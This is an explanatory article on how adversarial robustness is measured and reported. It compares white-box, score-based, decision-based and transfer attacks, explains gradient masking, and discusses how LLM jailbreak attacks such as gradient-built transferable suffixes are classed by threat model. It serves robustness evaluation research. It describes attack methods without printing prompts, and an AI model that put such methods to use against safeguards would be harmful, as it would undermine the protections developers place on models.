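# Comparing white-box and black-box attacks when reporting adversarial robustness

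## White-box attacks, black-box attacks and the tables that report them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the term with a picture of a panda. An image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, labels the original correctly but mislabels an altered copy that a person cannot tell from it. Researchers first reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples take little work to make. They changed every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the model's error, and a network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of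 the altered images.

Researchers measure a model's robustness by attacking it with a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A black-box attack uses no knowledge of the model's internals; at most, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs. In many papers, researchers run both kinds of attack against the same model and must decide whether to combine the results in one table, or even one number, or report them separately.

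### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

A robustness measurement needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adopts the standard white-box version, in which the attacker wants a misclassification, knows the architecture, parameters and gradients, and may add to the input any change up to a fixed size ε, called the perturbation budget. For images, the budget often caps the change to each pixel value, for example at 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

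Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The ideal quantity behind it is a worst case, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an input with correct label y, f is the model, 𝒟 measures the distance between two inputs, and the loss L grows as the output gets more wrong. The maximum picks out the most damaging permitted version of each input, and the expectation averages over inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs that the model mislabels under at least one permitted change, and the true robust accuracy is one minus that share.

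In most cases nobody can compute the maximum. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8 steps in either direction allows up to 17 values for each, so there are up to about 10^3780 candidates to check. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because failures can be very rare. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. So researchers run an attack and use the worst input it finds in place of the true maximum.

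A successful attack shows that an input can be broken, but a failed attack doesn't show that the input is safe, because a better attack might break it. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for those test inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for defenders, who must show that no attack can succeed, while one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed.

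For a few models, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, so the gap between the two bounds can be measured. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested one such classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy and proved that it was at least 93.32%. The new attacks lowered the measured value to 93.96%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Most models have no such proof, and the upper bound from attacks can be very loose. For another defence in the same study, tested on small colour photographs, the reported figure was 66.9% and the retest gave 26.93%.

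For an image classifier, attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds, though papers differ on whether to count inputs that the model already got wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate is the share of attack *goals* achieved and an attacker may make many attempts at one goal. The rate also depends on a stated test of success. This test is trivial for a labelled photograph, but a person or program has to judge whether a language model's answer to a harmful request counts as a success.

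### How four kinds of attack search

The most common white-box attack is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the model's output more wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\right)$$

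The attack starts from a random point within the budget around x. At each step, it moves every pixel by a small amount α in its harmful direction, then returns any pixel outside the permitted set 𝒮 to the edge of that set (the projection Π). Their strongest test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 20 steps of size 2 under a budget of 8. The attack needs the parameters θ to compute the gradient.

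A score-based attack works without the model's gradients but uses the confidence score the model gives each class. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches by trial and error. It recolours a square patch at a random position, sends the altered image to the model, and checks whether the correct class's score has fallen relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. It keeps the change if so and discards it otherwise, then tries another patch. The patches shrink as the search continues, and the search stops when the predicted label changes or the queries run out. Other score-based attacks use the scores to estimate the gradient numerically and then follow that estimate.

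Sometimes the attacker sees only the final label. A small change to a correctly classified image usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which instead starts from an image the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original. Each round takes a random sideways step at constant distance from the original and then a small step closer, keeping a move only if the label is still wrong. The attack returns the distance of the smallest change it found, so a researcher who wants to report robust accuracy has to count the inputs for which that distance exceeds the budget. In 2017 the method came close to the gradient attacks of the day. On one ImageNet network, its median squared distance was about a third larger than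 that of the best of three gradient attacks. However, it needs many queries. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was not unusual for black-box attacks to need over 100,000 queries, while white-box attacks generally converged within 100 or 1,000 steps.

A transfer attack can be prepared without querying the target model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to train a substitute model for the same task, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the resulting examples to the target. These examples can fool the target because models that learned the same task often make the same mistakes, even when their architectures differ. The attacker needs suitable training data for the substitute, or a way to generate it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers trained the substitute on synthetic inputs labeled by the target, and a commercially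 hosted network then misclassified 84.24% of their adversarial examples. The share of examples that transfer varies greatly with the pair of models, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports a range from a few percent to almost 100%.

These methods are old for the field but still in use. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, uses both projected gradient descent and Square Attack, along with a later decision-based attack.

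### Gray-box access and jailbreaks

Gray-box access falls between white-box and black-box access. The attacker has partial internal information, such as the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The boundaries of the category are conventional. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts training data as part of white-box knowledge, so by its definition someone who has the parameters but lacks the training data is a gray-box attacker. Yet projected gradient descent runs just as well for that person, because it doesn't use the training data.

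Attacks on language models are often jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker starts from a harmful request and rewrites it or appends text to it. As with images, the attacker may develop the prompt on the target itself or on a different model and then transfer it. But the rewritten prompt need not stay close to the original, so the worst-case formula loses the budget that made it precise. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also becomes a source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. The judge is right about 80% of the time on both, but its mistakes are distributed differently, so the measured success rates average 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

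### Three readings of one table

Suppose a laboratory tests a defended classifier on 1,000 images, and the classifier labels 850 correctly when there is no attack. The results below are for four attacks on this classifier, all with the same perturbation budget. The success rate is the share of those 850 images that an attack causes the classifier to mislabel. The numbers are invented.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
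|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Parameters and gradients | 51.0% | 40% |
| Score-based | Confidence scores | 57.8% | 32% |
| Decision-based | Final labels | 61.2% | 28% |
| Transfer | A substitute model | 71.4% | 16% |

Someone who designs attacks will compare the rows to find out which attack is better. On this test, 40% is more than 16%, but it is a further claim that gradient descent is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such claims hold up only if the two numbers estimate comparable quantities, which they call estimands. Here the rows differ both in how well each attack searches and in what each attacker had to work with. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results show how much the second difference can matter. They ran the same seven-step gradient attack against one defended network three times, changing only the model that supplied the gradients.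 The defended network's accuracy was 50.0% with its own gradients, 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on unaltered images. With no attack, its accuracy was 87.3%.

A designer of defences asks *which defence is better*, and this table can't answer that until it has a second column for a rival. Even then the answer may depend on the row. Among the defences that Croce and Hein retested in 2020, one by Zhang and Wang kept 64.42% accuracy under a white-box gradient attack, ahead of the 61.74% for one by Carmon and colleagues. Under the black-box Square Attack the order flipped, with 59.12% for Zhang and Wang and 66.63% for Carmon and colleagues. (A black-box attack that does better than a gradient attack, as happened to Zhang and Wang's defence, is a common sign of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless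 to attacks without removing the inputs that fool the model.)

The person running a classifier wants to know how safe it is, which depends on who will attack it and with what. If outsiders see only labels, the decision-based row is a rough guide to what they could do. If the parameters are public, the gradient row is the relevant one. Either figure is an upper bound on robustness, so the system may be weaker than the table suggests. Both figures also cover only attackers who keep to the perturbation budget, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions how relevant and realistic that restriction is as a model of security threats.

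### One table or several

Papers differ in how they present white-box and black-box results. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues put white-box and transfer results in one table, with a column for the source of the gradients. Croce and Hein gave each attack its own column and added a combined result. More recent papers often separate the two. *CIARD* (2025) has separate white-box and black-box tables. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) does the same, on the grounds that transfer attacks give a practical measure of robustness beyond white-box optimization. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on video anomaly detection, reports black-box results in their own appendix section and says that white-box attacks are less common in real applications but make a rigorous stress test.

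Researchers disagree about whether to report white-box and black-box results separately or together. Those who favour separation argue that the results measure different things. A white-box result estimates how well the model withstands the most damaging change the budget permits, while a black-box result estimates how far an outsider with a given kind of access would get. A reader who sees both combined in one ranking or number can't tell which one it measures. Those who favour combining the results argue that every attack searches for an input within the budget that fools the model, and that an attack that finds one has exposed a weakness whatever access it used. Leaving that attack out of the table, they argue, can make a broken defence look sound.

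## The access an attack uses and the access an attacker is assumed to have

"White-box" can describe an algorithm or an attacker. Projected gradient descent is a white-box algorithm because it needs the model's parameters to compute gradients. A white-box attacker has those parameters but doesn't have to use a white-box algorithm. They can instead run a score-based attack, which uses only the model's confidence scores, and query their own copy of the model as often as they like. The same full-access attacker may therefore be assumed for every attack in a table, even if some use gradients and others use only scores.

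Researchers on image classifiers have for years included black-box attacks in white-box evaluations. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard of defended classifiers in what they call a "fully white-box setting", where the attacker knows the whole model. They test each classifier with three white-box attacks and the Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, use the same four attacks. They call the Square Attack black-box, referring to the access the algorithm uses, but still place their evaluation under the usual white-box threat model, which describes the access the attacker is assumed to have.

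An attacker who has the model's weights can sometimes do better with an attack that uses only its scores. In 2019, Andriushchenko and colleagues used the Square Attack to bring TRADES, a well-known defended digit classifier, down to 92.58% robust accuracy, lower than the best white-box attack had brought it.

### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs passing as harmless than about the reverse. Capabilities are what the attacker may change. For photographs, a perturbation budget usually limits the changes, but a malware author can change as much of the program as they like provided it still does its damage. Without some limit, the attacker could swap the picture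 for a different one or corrupt the model's weights, and every defence would fail.

Most papers compress the attacker's knowledge into one word, white-box or black-box, and the words have worn thin. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper, notes that some researchers say "black-box" of an attacker who knows how the defender trained the model, and others say it of an attack that doesn't target the defence at all. Athalye and colleagues suggested in the same year that authors list what the attacker knows instead:

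- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- any randomness the model uses when it runs (the values drawn, or only their distribution)
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can send queries and what comes back

A threat model does not specify the attack algorithm. Carlini and colleagues say that it "must not constrain the approach an attacker takes". Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and reached a similar view. They classify the attacks separately by method and by what the attacker knows and can query, and treat the two classifications as independent.

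### What a defender may keep secret

Carlini and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows a classifier's defence algorithm, even in a black-box threat model. They take this assumption from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, published in 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

The defender may still keep something small secret, as cryptographers keep keys secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for every input meet both requirements. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it from the observed output to recover the vector.

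A defence can look strong or weak depending on how much the attacker knows. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that rebuilds each image from patches of clean images. They reduced its accuracy to 0%, but noted that it may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't fully know how it rebuilds the images.

Evaluators have to judge a defence under the threat model its designers claimed. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance. Fooling it with a different kind of change is informative but doesn't disprove the claim. The same applies to access. Athalye and colleagues left one defence out of their study because its designers had claimed only black-box security. But in their view, any compelling threat model lets the attacker at least know the architecture and the training algorithm, and send queries.

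### Three motives for an evaluation

Which attacker to assume depends on why anyone is running the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons.

Some evaluators expect a real attacker. If a company runs a spam filter and spammers can't get at the model, the relevant attacker knows how such filters work and can send e-mails. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has a scope that suits this motive, with single-turn, black-box attacks that work through the prompt alone. (Whether outsiders really are so limited is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

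Other evaluators want to know the worst that could happen, whether or not anyone is attacking the model. A self-driving car's vision system, for example, will encounter odd lighting and dirty lenses that nobody designed. The attacker in such an evaluation stands in for chance, so there is no reason to limit its knowledge of the weights. The evaluator should use full access and any algorithm that helps, because a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the search was more thorough.

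The remaining motive is scientific. People and classifiers do about equally well on many ordinary images, but tiny changes to an image can leave a classifier doing no better than guessing. Researchers want to measure this gap between classifiers and people, which also calls for full access to the model.

Carlini and colleagues add that all three motives require an estimate of the *maximum* vulnerability. A low-effort black-box attack isn't enough even for the company with the spam filter, which wants to test against the best attack its spammers could run.

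An evaluator may also use more access than the assumed attacker has. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tests whether attacks that alter a language model itself help to predict how badly it will do against the strongest attack that only changes the input. The predictions come from linear regressions on the success rates of a few attacks at a time. Including tampering attacks raised R², the share of the variation that the regression accounts for, by 0.05 to 0.1, a modest gain that the paper considers a conservative estimate. A tampering success rate is evidence about the risk from users who can only type prompts, but it would be a mistake to list it as a result those users achieved.

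### A score-only attack on a public model

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has a leaderboard with a column headed "Threat model". For one defended version of Llama-2-7B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, the column lists "White-box access" for one attack, "Logprob access" for another, which uses token probabilities, and "Black-box access" for two more. The column records the access each attack used, even though anyone attacking this model can get the weights. This helps people choose an attack, but a reader who takes the heading literally will think that the black-box rows describe a different and weaker attacker.

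Papers also label the same attack differently. The attack with the "Logprob access" label combines a written template with a suffix that random search improves. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes this method as gray-box, while *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) classes it as "white-box transferable". Each label fits some stage of the attack. Finding the suffix required token probabilities, but afterwards anyone could paste the finished text into a chat window.

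A score-only result on a public model can therefore have two meanings. It can be one more attempt by an attacker who could have used any method, which gives a possibly loose bound on worst-case robustness, or it can simulate an attack on a different model whose owner reveals only scores. The same number estimates a different quantity in each case, and readers can learn which one the researcher meant only from the caption.

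### A prompt built with another model's gradients

Luo and Han compare 19 attacks and 15 defences for language models under a single threat model, which they call direct, black-box and single-turn. The attacker types one prompt and sees only the text that comes back. White-box techniques need more access than this, but Luo and Han allow the prompts these techniques produce if the attacker can use them without seeing inside the target.

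I think it is right in principle to count transfer attacks from open models as black-box, because access means access to the target. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also counts them this way. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) list transferable suffixes under white-box attacks, but their paper classifies techniques, so this needn't conflict with Luo and Han's threat model.

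The principle fails where the substitute and the target are the same model. Luo and Han tested an attack called DSN on six models, using five suffixes that they made or collected. Two of the suffixes came from Vicuna-7B and three from Llama2-7B, open models that were also among the six targets. DSN succeeded on 93% of goals against Vicuna and 97% against Llama2, but in those two cases it was a gradient attack on the target itself. Against the other four models, it succeeded on 30%, 94%, 13% and 2% of goals.

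This changes which of two methods ranks higher. Across all six targets, DSN averages 54.8% and GCG, an older gradient method, averages 49.7%. Luo and Han made some of the GCG suffixes on the same two models. Without those two targets, GCG leads by 39.0% to 34.8%. All six targets are older models, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the same problem can arise in any study that uses open models to both build and test prompts.

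### An attacker who doesn't know about the defence

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to the model and didn't know which defence they faced. Carlini and colleagues (2019) see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had earlier used such an attacker to show that some defences failed even without the attacker knowing about them. According to the 2019 paper, the pair regret not making this purpose explicit.

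The earlier use was sound, because a defence that fails against an unaware attacker will also fail against an informed one. Surviving an unaware attacker is much weaker evidence of robustness. Chao and colleagues likewise note that jailbreak prompts carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against the defended one. The same caution applies to Luo and Han's results. Their strongest combination of defences cut attack success by an average of 97.4%, but they chose the five test attacks for their success against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences.

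A table of white-box results can still include an attack that ignores the defence, as a weak choice by an attacker who could have made a better one. But the threat model shouldn't assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

### Weights that leak

Suppose a company reports robustness only against attackers who can send queries, and a year later the model's weights leak. The report is still correct about the attacker it described, but the company now faces attackers who have the weights. Every successful attack in the report is still evidence of a weakness, but the failed attacks are now much weaker evidence of robustness, because the new attackers can try things that the old one couldn't.

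Weights fit poorly with Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a secret. If they leak, replacing them means training another model, and even that may not undo the damage, because Mądry and colleagues' transfer results showed that gradients from one trained copy of a network can help to fool another. A company that relies on secret weights can therefore use a white-box result to estimate how vulnerable its model would be after a leak.

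An attacker can control the hardware a model runs on without having access to its weights. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the weights. The attacker can send the model unlimited queries but still has only black-box access.

### When two rows share a threat model

One way to test whether two rows of a results table share a threat model is to define a single attacker for the whole table, specifying the attacker's goal, the permitted changes, what the attacker knows about the target, and how the attacker can query it. The rows share the threat model if that attacker could have carried out both attacks as the researcher did, including the preparation. An attack may use less access than the attacker has, but not more.

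For attacks that change only the input, with the same goal and budget, the answers come out as follows.

| Attack | Attacker with the weights | Outsider who sees scores | Outsider who sees only the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the target | Yes | No | No |
| Score-based | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built on a different model, then transferred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
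| "Transferred" from the target itself | Yes | No | No |

The transfer row applies only if the outsider can get a suitable substitute model. For language models, the rows must also use the same harmful requests and the same definition of success, both of which Chouldechova and colleagues include in the threat model.

Passing this test doesn't make a comparison between two attacks fair. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones run under tighter restrictions. When they gave one older attack the help of substitute models, which the threat model allowed, the result overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better. To rank attacks fairly, an evaluator should let each one use everything the threat model allows.

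An attacker who has the weights can run every type of attack, so a table can legitimately mix white-box and black-box attacks if the report names that attacker. Every row is then an estimate of the same worst-case accuracy. In the invented table of the previous section, the score-based attack's 57.8% would be a looser upper bound on that accuracy than the 51.0% from gradient descent. To report the classifier's accuracy against outsiders who see only scores, the laboratory would have to name that kind of attacker instead and remove the gradient row.

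## Whether white-box attacks should always do at least as well

Because an attacker who has a model's weights can also run every black-box attack, one might expect white-box results always to look at least as strong as black-box results on the same model. They usually do, but Croce and Hein's retest of Zhang and Wang's defence went the other way, and so have many other tests. The expectation rests on a nesting argument with three steps:

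1. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
2. So the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack under the same perturbation budget.
3. The gradient attacks that researchers actually run come close to the best white-box attack.

The first two steps hold for attackers with equal resources. The third is a guess about particular algorithms, and in practice it often fails.

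### Attackers with equal resources

Carlini and colleagues describe white-box attacks as a "strict super-set" of black-box attacks. To see what follows, let c_a(x) be 1 if the model still labels input x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Let B be the set of attacks open to the outsider and W the set open to the attacker with the weights. Since W contains all of B,

$$R_W=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_{a\in W}c_a(x)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_{a\in B}c_a(x)\right]=R_B$$

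R_W and R_B are the lowest robust accuracies the white-box and black-box attackers could reach, respectively. Adding attacks to a set can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

White-box and black-box attacks can tie, so Carlini and colleagues' claim that white-box attacks should do "strictly better" is too strong. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues ran three score-based attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Each reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, which no white-box attack can improve on.

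The two attackers also need the same resources apart from the weights. If only the black-box attacker has the training data, for example, only that attacker can use it to train a substitute model. Computation matters too. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with a defence called Clean Logit Pairing. A single run of white-box gradient descent left it with 62.4% robust accuracy, while a single run of the black-box Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, left it with 6.1%. Using 10,000 runs of gradient descent from different starting points lowered the figure to 4.1%, below the Square Attack's result. Athalye and colleagues see no point in artificially limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, so a white-box result from a short search is weak evidence of what a white-box attacker could do.

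### How gradient masking hides adversarial examples

A gradient describes how the loss responds to an extremely small change in the input. Gradient-based attacks use it to choose a much larger step, which works on ordinary networks because the loss usually keeps rising for some distance in the gradient's direction. With gradient masking, the gradient no longer reliably indicates how the loss will change over a step of that size.

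Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the classifier. A pixel value of 100 becomes 96, and so does 100.001, so this small change doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero. The same is true at almost every other value. Projected gradient descent multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the attack never moves from its starting point and the researcher records that it failed.

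But a budget of 8 lets the attacker raise that pixel from 100 to 108, which rounds to 112 instead of 96, so the classifier sees a change of 16. The inputs that fool the model are still within the budget, and the Square Attack can find them because it makes large changes and reads the resulting scores.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way someone designed a defence. They distinguish three causes:

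- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, so each gradient describes a slightly different model from the one the attacker will face next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence puts its input through a very long chain of computation.

Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot classifiers whose gradients came out as exactly zero during attacks. The classifiers were often completely confident in their answers, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic caused the zeros. A modified loss function avoided the problem.

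When a black-box attack beats a gradient attack, the first two steps of the nesting argument show that the evaluation is faulty. Suppose the gradient attack leaves robust accuracy R_G and the black-box attack leaves a lower R_S. An attacker with the weights could also run the black-box attack, so R_W is at most R_S. The gradient result therefore overstates worst-case robustness by at least R_G − R_S. Uesato and colleagues call the full overstatement the model's *obscurity* to an attack, defined as the true average loss under the worst permitted changes minus the loss that the attack measured.

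A reversal doesn't prove that the defence is worthless, because the true robust accuracy may be only slightly below the reported one. It also doesn't show whether the cause is masking, which is only one possibility; it could also be a bad step size or a gradient attack that was stopped too early.

### Checking one attack against another

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues apply this reasoning by asking researchers to try at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and at least one decision-based attack, and to confirm that the gradient-free attacks succeed less often than the gradient attack. A decision-based attack is useful because it needs only the label, so it can still work when a defence disables score-based attacks as well as gradient-based ones, for example by thresholding the scores it returns.

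The guide also recommends a transfer attack from a substitute that is as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing classifier, the classifier without those layers is a good substitute because the defence hasn't masked its gradients. The researcher should choose examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. This attack, too, should succeed less often than the white-box attack.

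A white-box attack can break more images overall and still miss some that a black-box attack breaks. In the invented table earlier, gradient descent broke 340 of the 850 correctly classified images and the score-based attack broke 272, which is the expected order. But from those totals we can't tell whether the score-based attack broke no images that gradient descent missed, or as many as 272. Carlini and colleagues say there should be very few such images. If there are any, they advise the researcher to look at them, check whether they are related, and investigate why the white-box attack failed on them.

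### Published defences re-examined in 2018

Two groups showed in 2018 how often the third step of the argument failed. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, each under the threat model its designers had stated. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those fell to 9% accuracy or less, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, fell to 55%. The other two were as robust as their designers had claimed. One was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples.

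Most of the new attacks were gradient attacks that the group had repaired. Where a defence contained a step with no useful gradient, the group ran that step normally but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Where a defence made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many such choices. They looked for a better white-box attack until the third step held.

One of the defences, thermometer encoding, had already failed the black-box check in its designers' own paper. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, much as a thermometer shows a temperature by how far it has filled. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. The gap showed that the white-box figure was at least 13 percentage points too high, but such a gap can give little idea of the full error. Athalye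 and colleagues then brought accuracy down to 30%, so the white-box figure had been at least 50 points too high.

Uesato and colleagues used a gradient-free attack called SPSA. At each step, the attack picks random directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount. It measures the loss after moving in each direction and in its opposite, then averages the differences to estimate the gradient. The group used up to 8,192 directions per step. Because the pixel changes are small but not infinitesimal, the estimate can capture effects that an exact gradient misses.

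Their results for four defences and for adversarial training follow. SPSA succeeded against the first two defences, and gradient attacks on the complete model defeated the next two.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original style of test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 75% | under 10% (SPSA) |
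| A denoising network in front of the classifier | 75% | 0% (gradient descent) |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% (averaged gradients) |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 51% (SPSA) |

Athalye and colleagues also attacked PixelDefend. Their repaired gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 9%, close to the SPSA result, so the black-box result was a good estimate of what a better white-box attack could achieve.

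The denoising network's designers made a different mistake. They labelled their test white-box, but it was a transfer attack from the undefended classifier. The network had no masked gradients, and ordinary gradient descent through the whole model broke it completely.

On the adversarially trained model, the results came in the expected order. SPSA succeeded and gradient descent failed on only 0.2% of the images, or about two in a test of 1,000. This per-image comparison is much better evidence against masking than the two averages, although Uesato and colleagues still call it "far from conclusive".

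### The Square Attack against gradient descent

Digit classifiers trained by Mądry and colleagues and by the designers of TRADES give a harder test of the third step, because many researchers had already attacked them with no limit on computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack 50 times on each image with up to 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million queries per image. This lowered the TRADES model's accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier white-box attack. On Mądry and colleagues' model, the Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.25%, slightly short of the white-box record of 88.13%. After years of work, the best gradient attacks were within one percentage point of the Square Attack on both models, so the third step was nearly right here.

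The expectation that white-box attacks do at least as well as black-box attacks failed badly when Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the perturbation budget for a digit classifier. Mądry and colleagues had trained the classifier to withstand small changes to every pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead limited the total change, measured as Euclidean distance, and gave each black-box attack up to 10,000 queries.

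| Attack | Robust accuracy at distance 2.0 | Robust accuracy at distance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% |
| Gradient descent, 100 runs | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| SignHunter (black-box) | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| SimBA (black-box) | 87.6% | 75.8% |
| Bandits (black-box) | 80.1% | 32.4% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 16.7% | 2.4% |

Whether this check detects masking depends on which black-box attack the researcher chooses. At distance 2.0, only the Square Attack exposed the masking. SignHunter, SimBA and Bandits each gave the expected order and so showed no sign of it. SignHunter did poorly because it searches only the corners of a box that fits inside the permitted region, which is unrelated to the classifier's robustness.

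### Showing both results side by side

Readers can notice a reversal only if the paper gives both white-box and black-box results for the same model, images and budget. The original thermometer encoding paper reported both, so Athalye and colleagues could point to the warning sign in it. Either result alone can mislead. In a test on face images in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a privacy defence called MID kept 88.8% accuracy under the black-box Square Attack and 0.9% under a gradient attack. The black-box figure alone would have made MID look very robust.

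This is a good reason to put white-box and black-box results in one table, but it doesn't by itself justify merging them into one number. For thermometer encoding, taking the lower of the two results would have given 67%, which is a better upper bound than 80%, but a reader who saw only 67% could not have known that the gradient attack had failed.

It also helps to repeat the comparison at each perturbation budget. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed under black-box attacks and under attacks that used gradients from a substitute for the compression step. Against another defence, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or close to it in most tests. At a budget of 16, though, the substitute's gradients sometimes worked better, a sign that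 gradient masking had begun to appear.

### When both kinds of attack fail

Many papers now treat the expected order as evidence that there is no gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does this for an image defence. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 31.2% to 37.2% for gradient attacks and 18.7% to 31.5% for gradient-free and black-box attacks, and concludes that the pattern indicates "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". The nesting argument doesn't support that inference. Although a reversal proves a fault, the expected order doesn't rule one out, because a weak black-box attack would also produce it. In the malware study, the decision-based attack used an average of only 1,923 queries.

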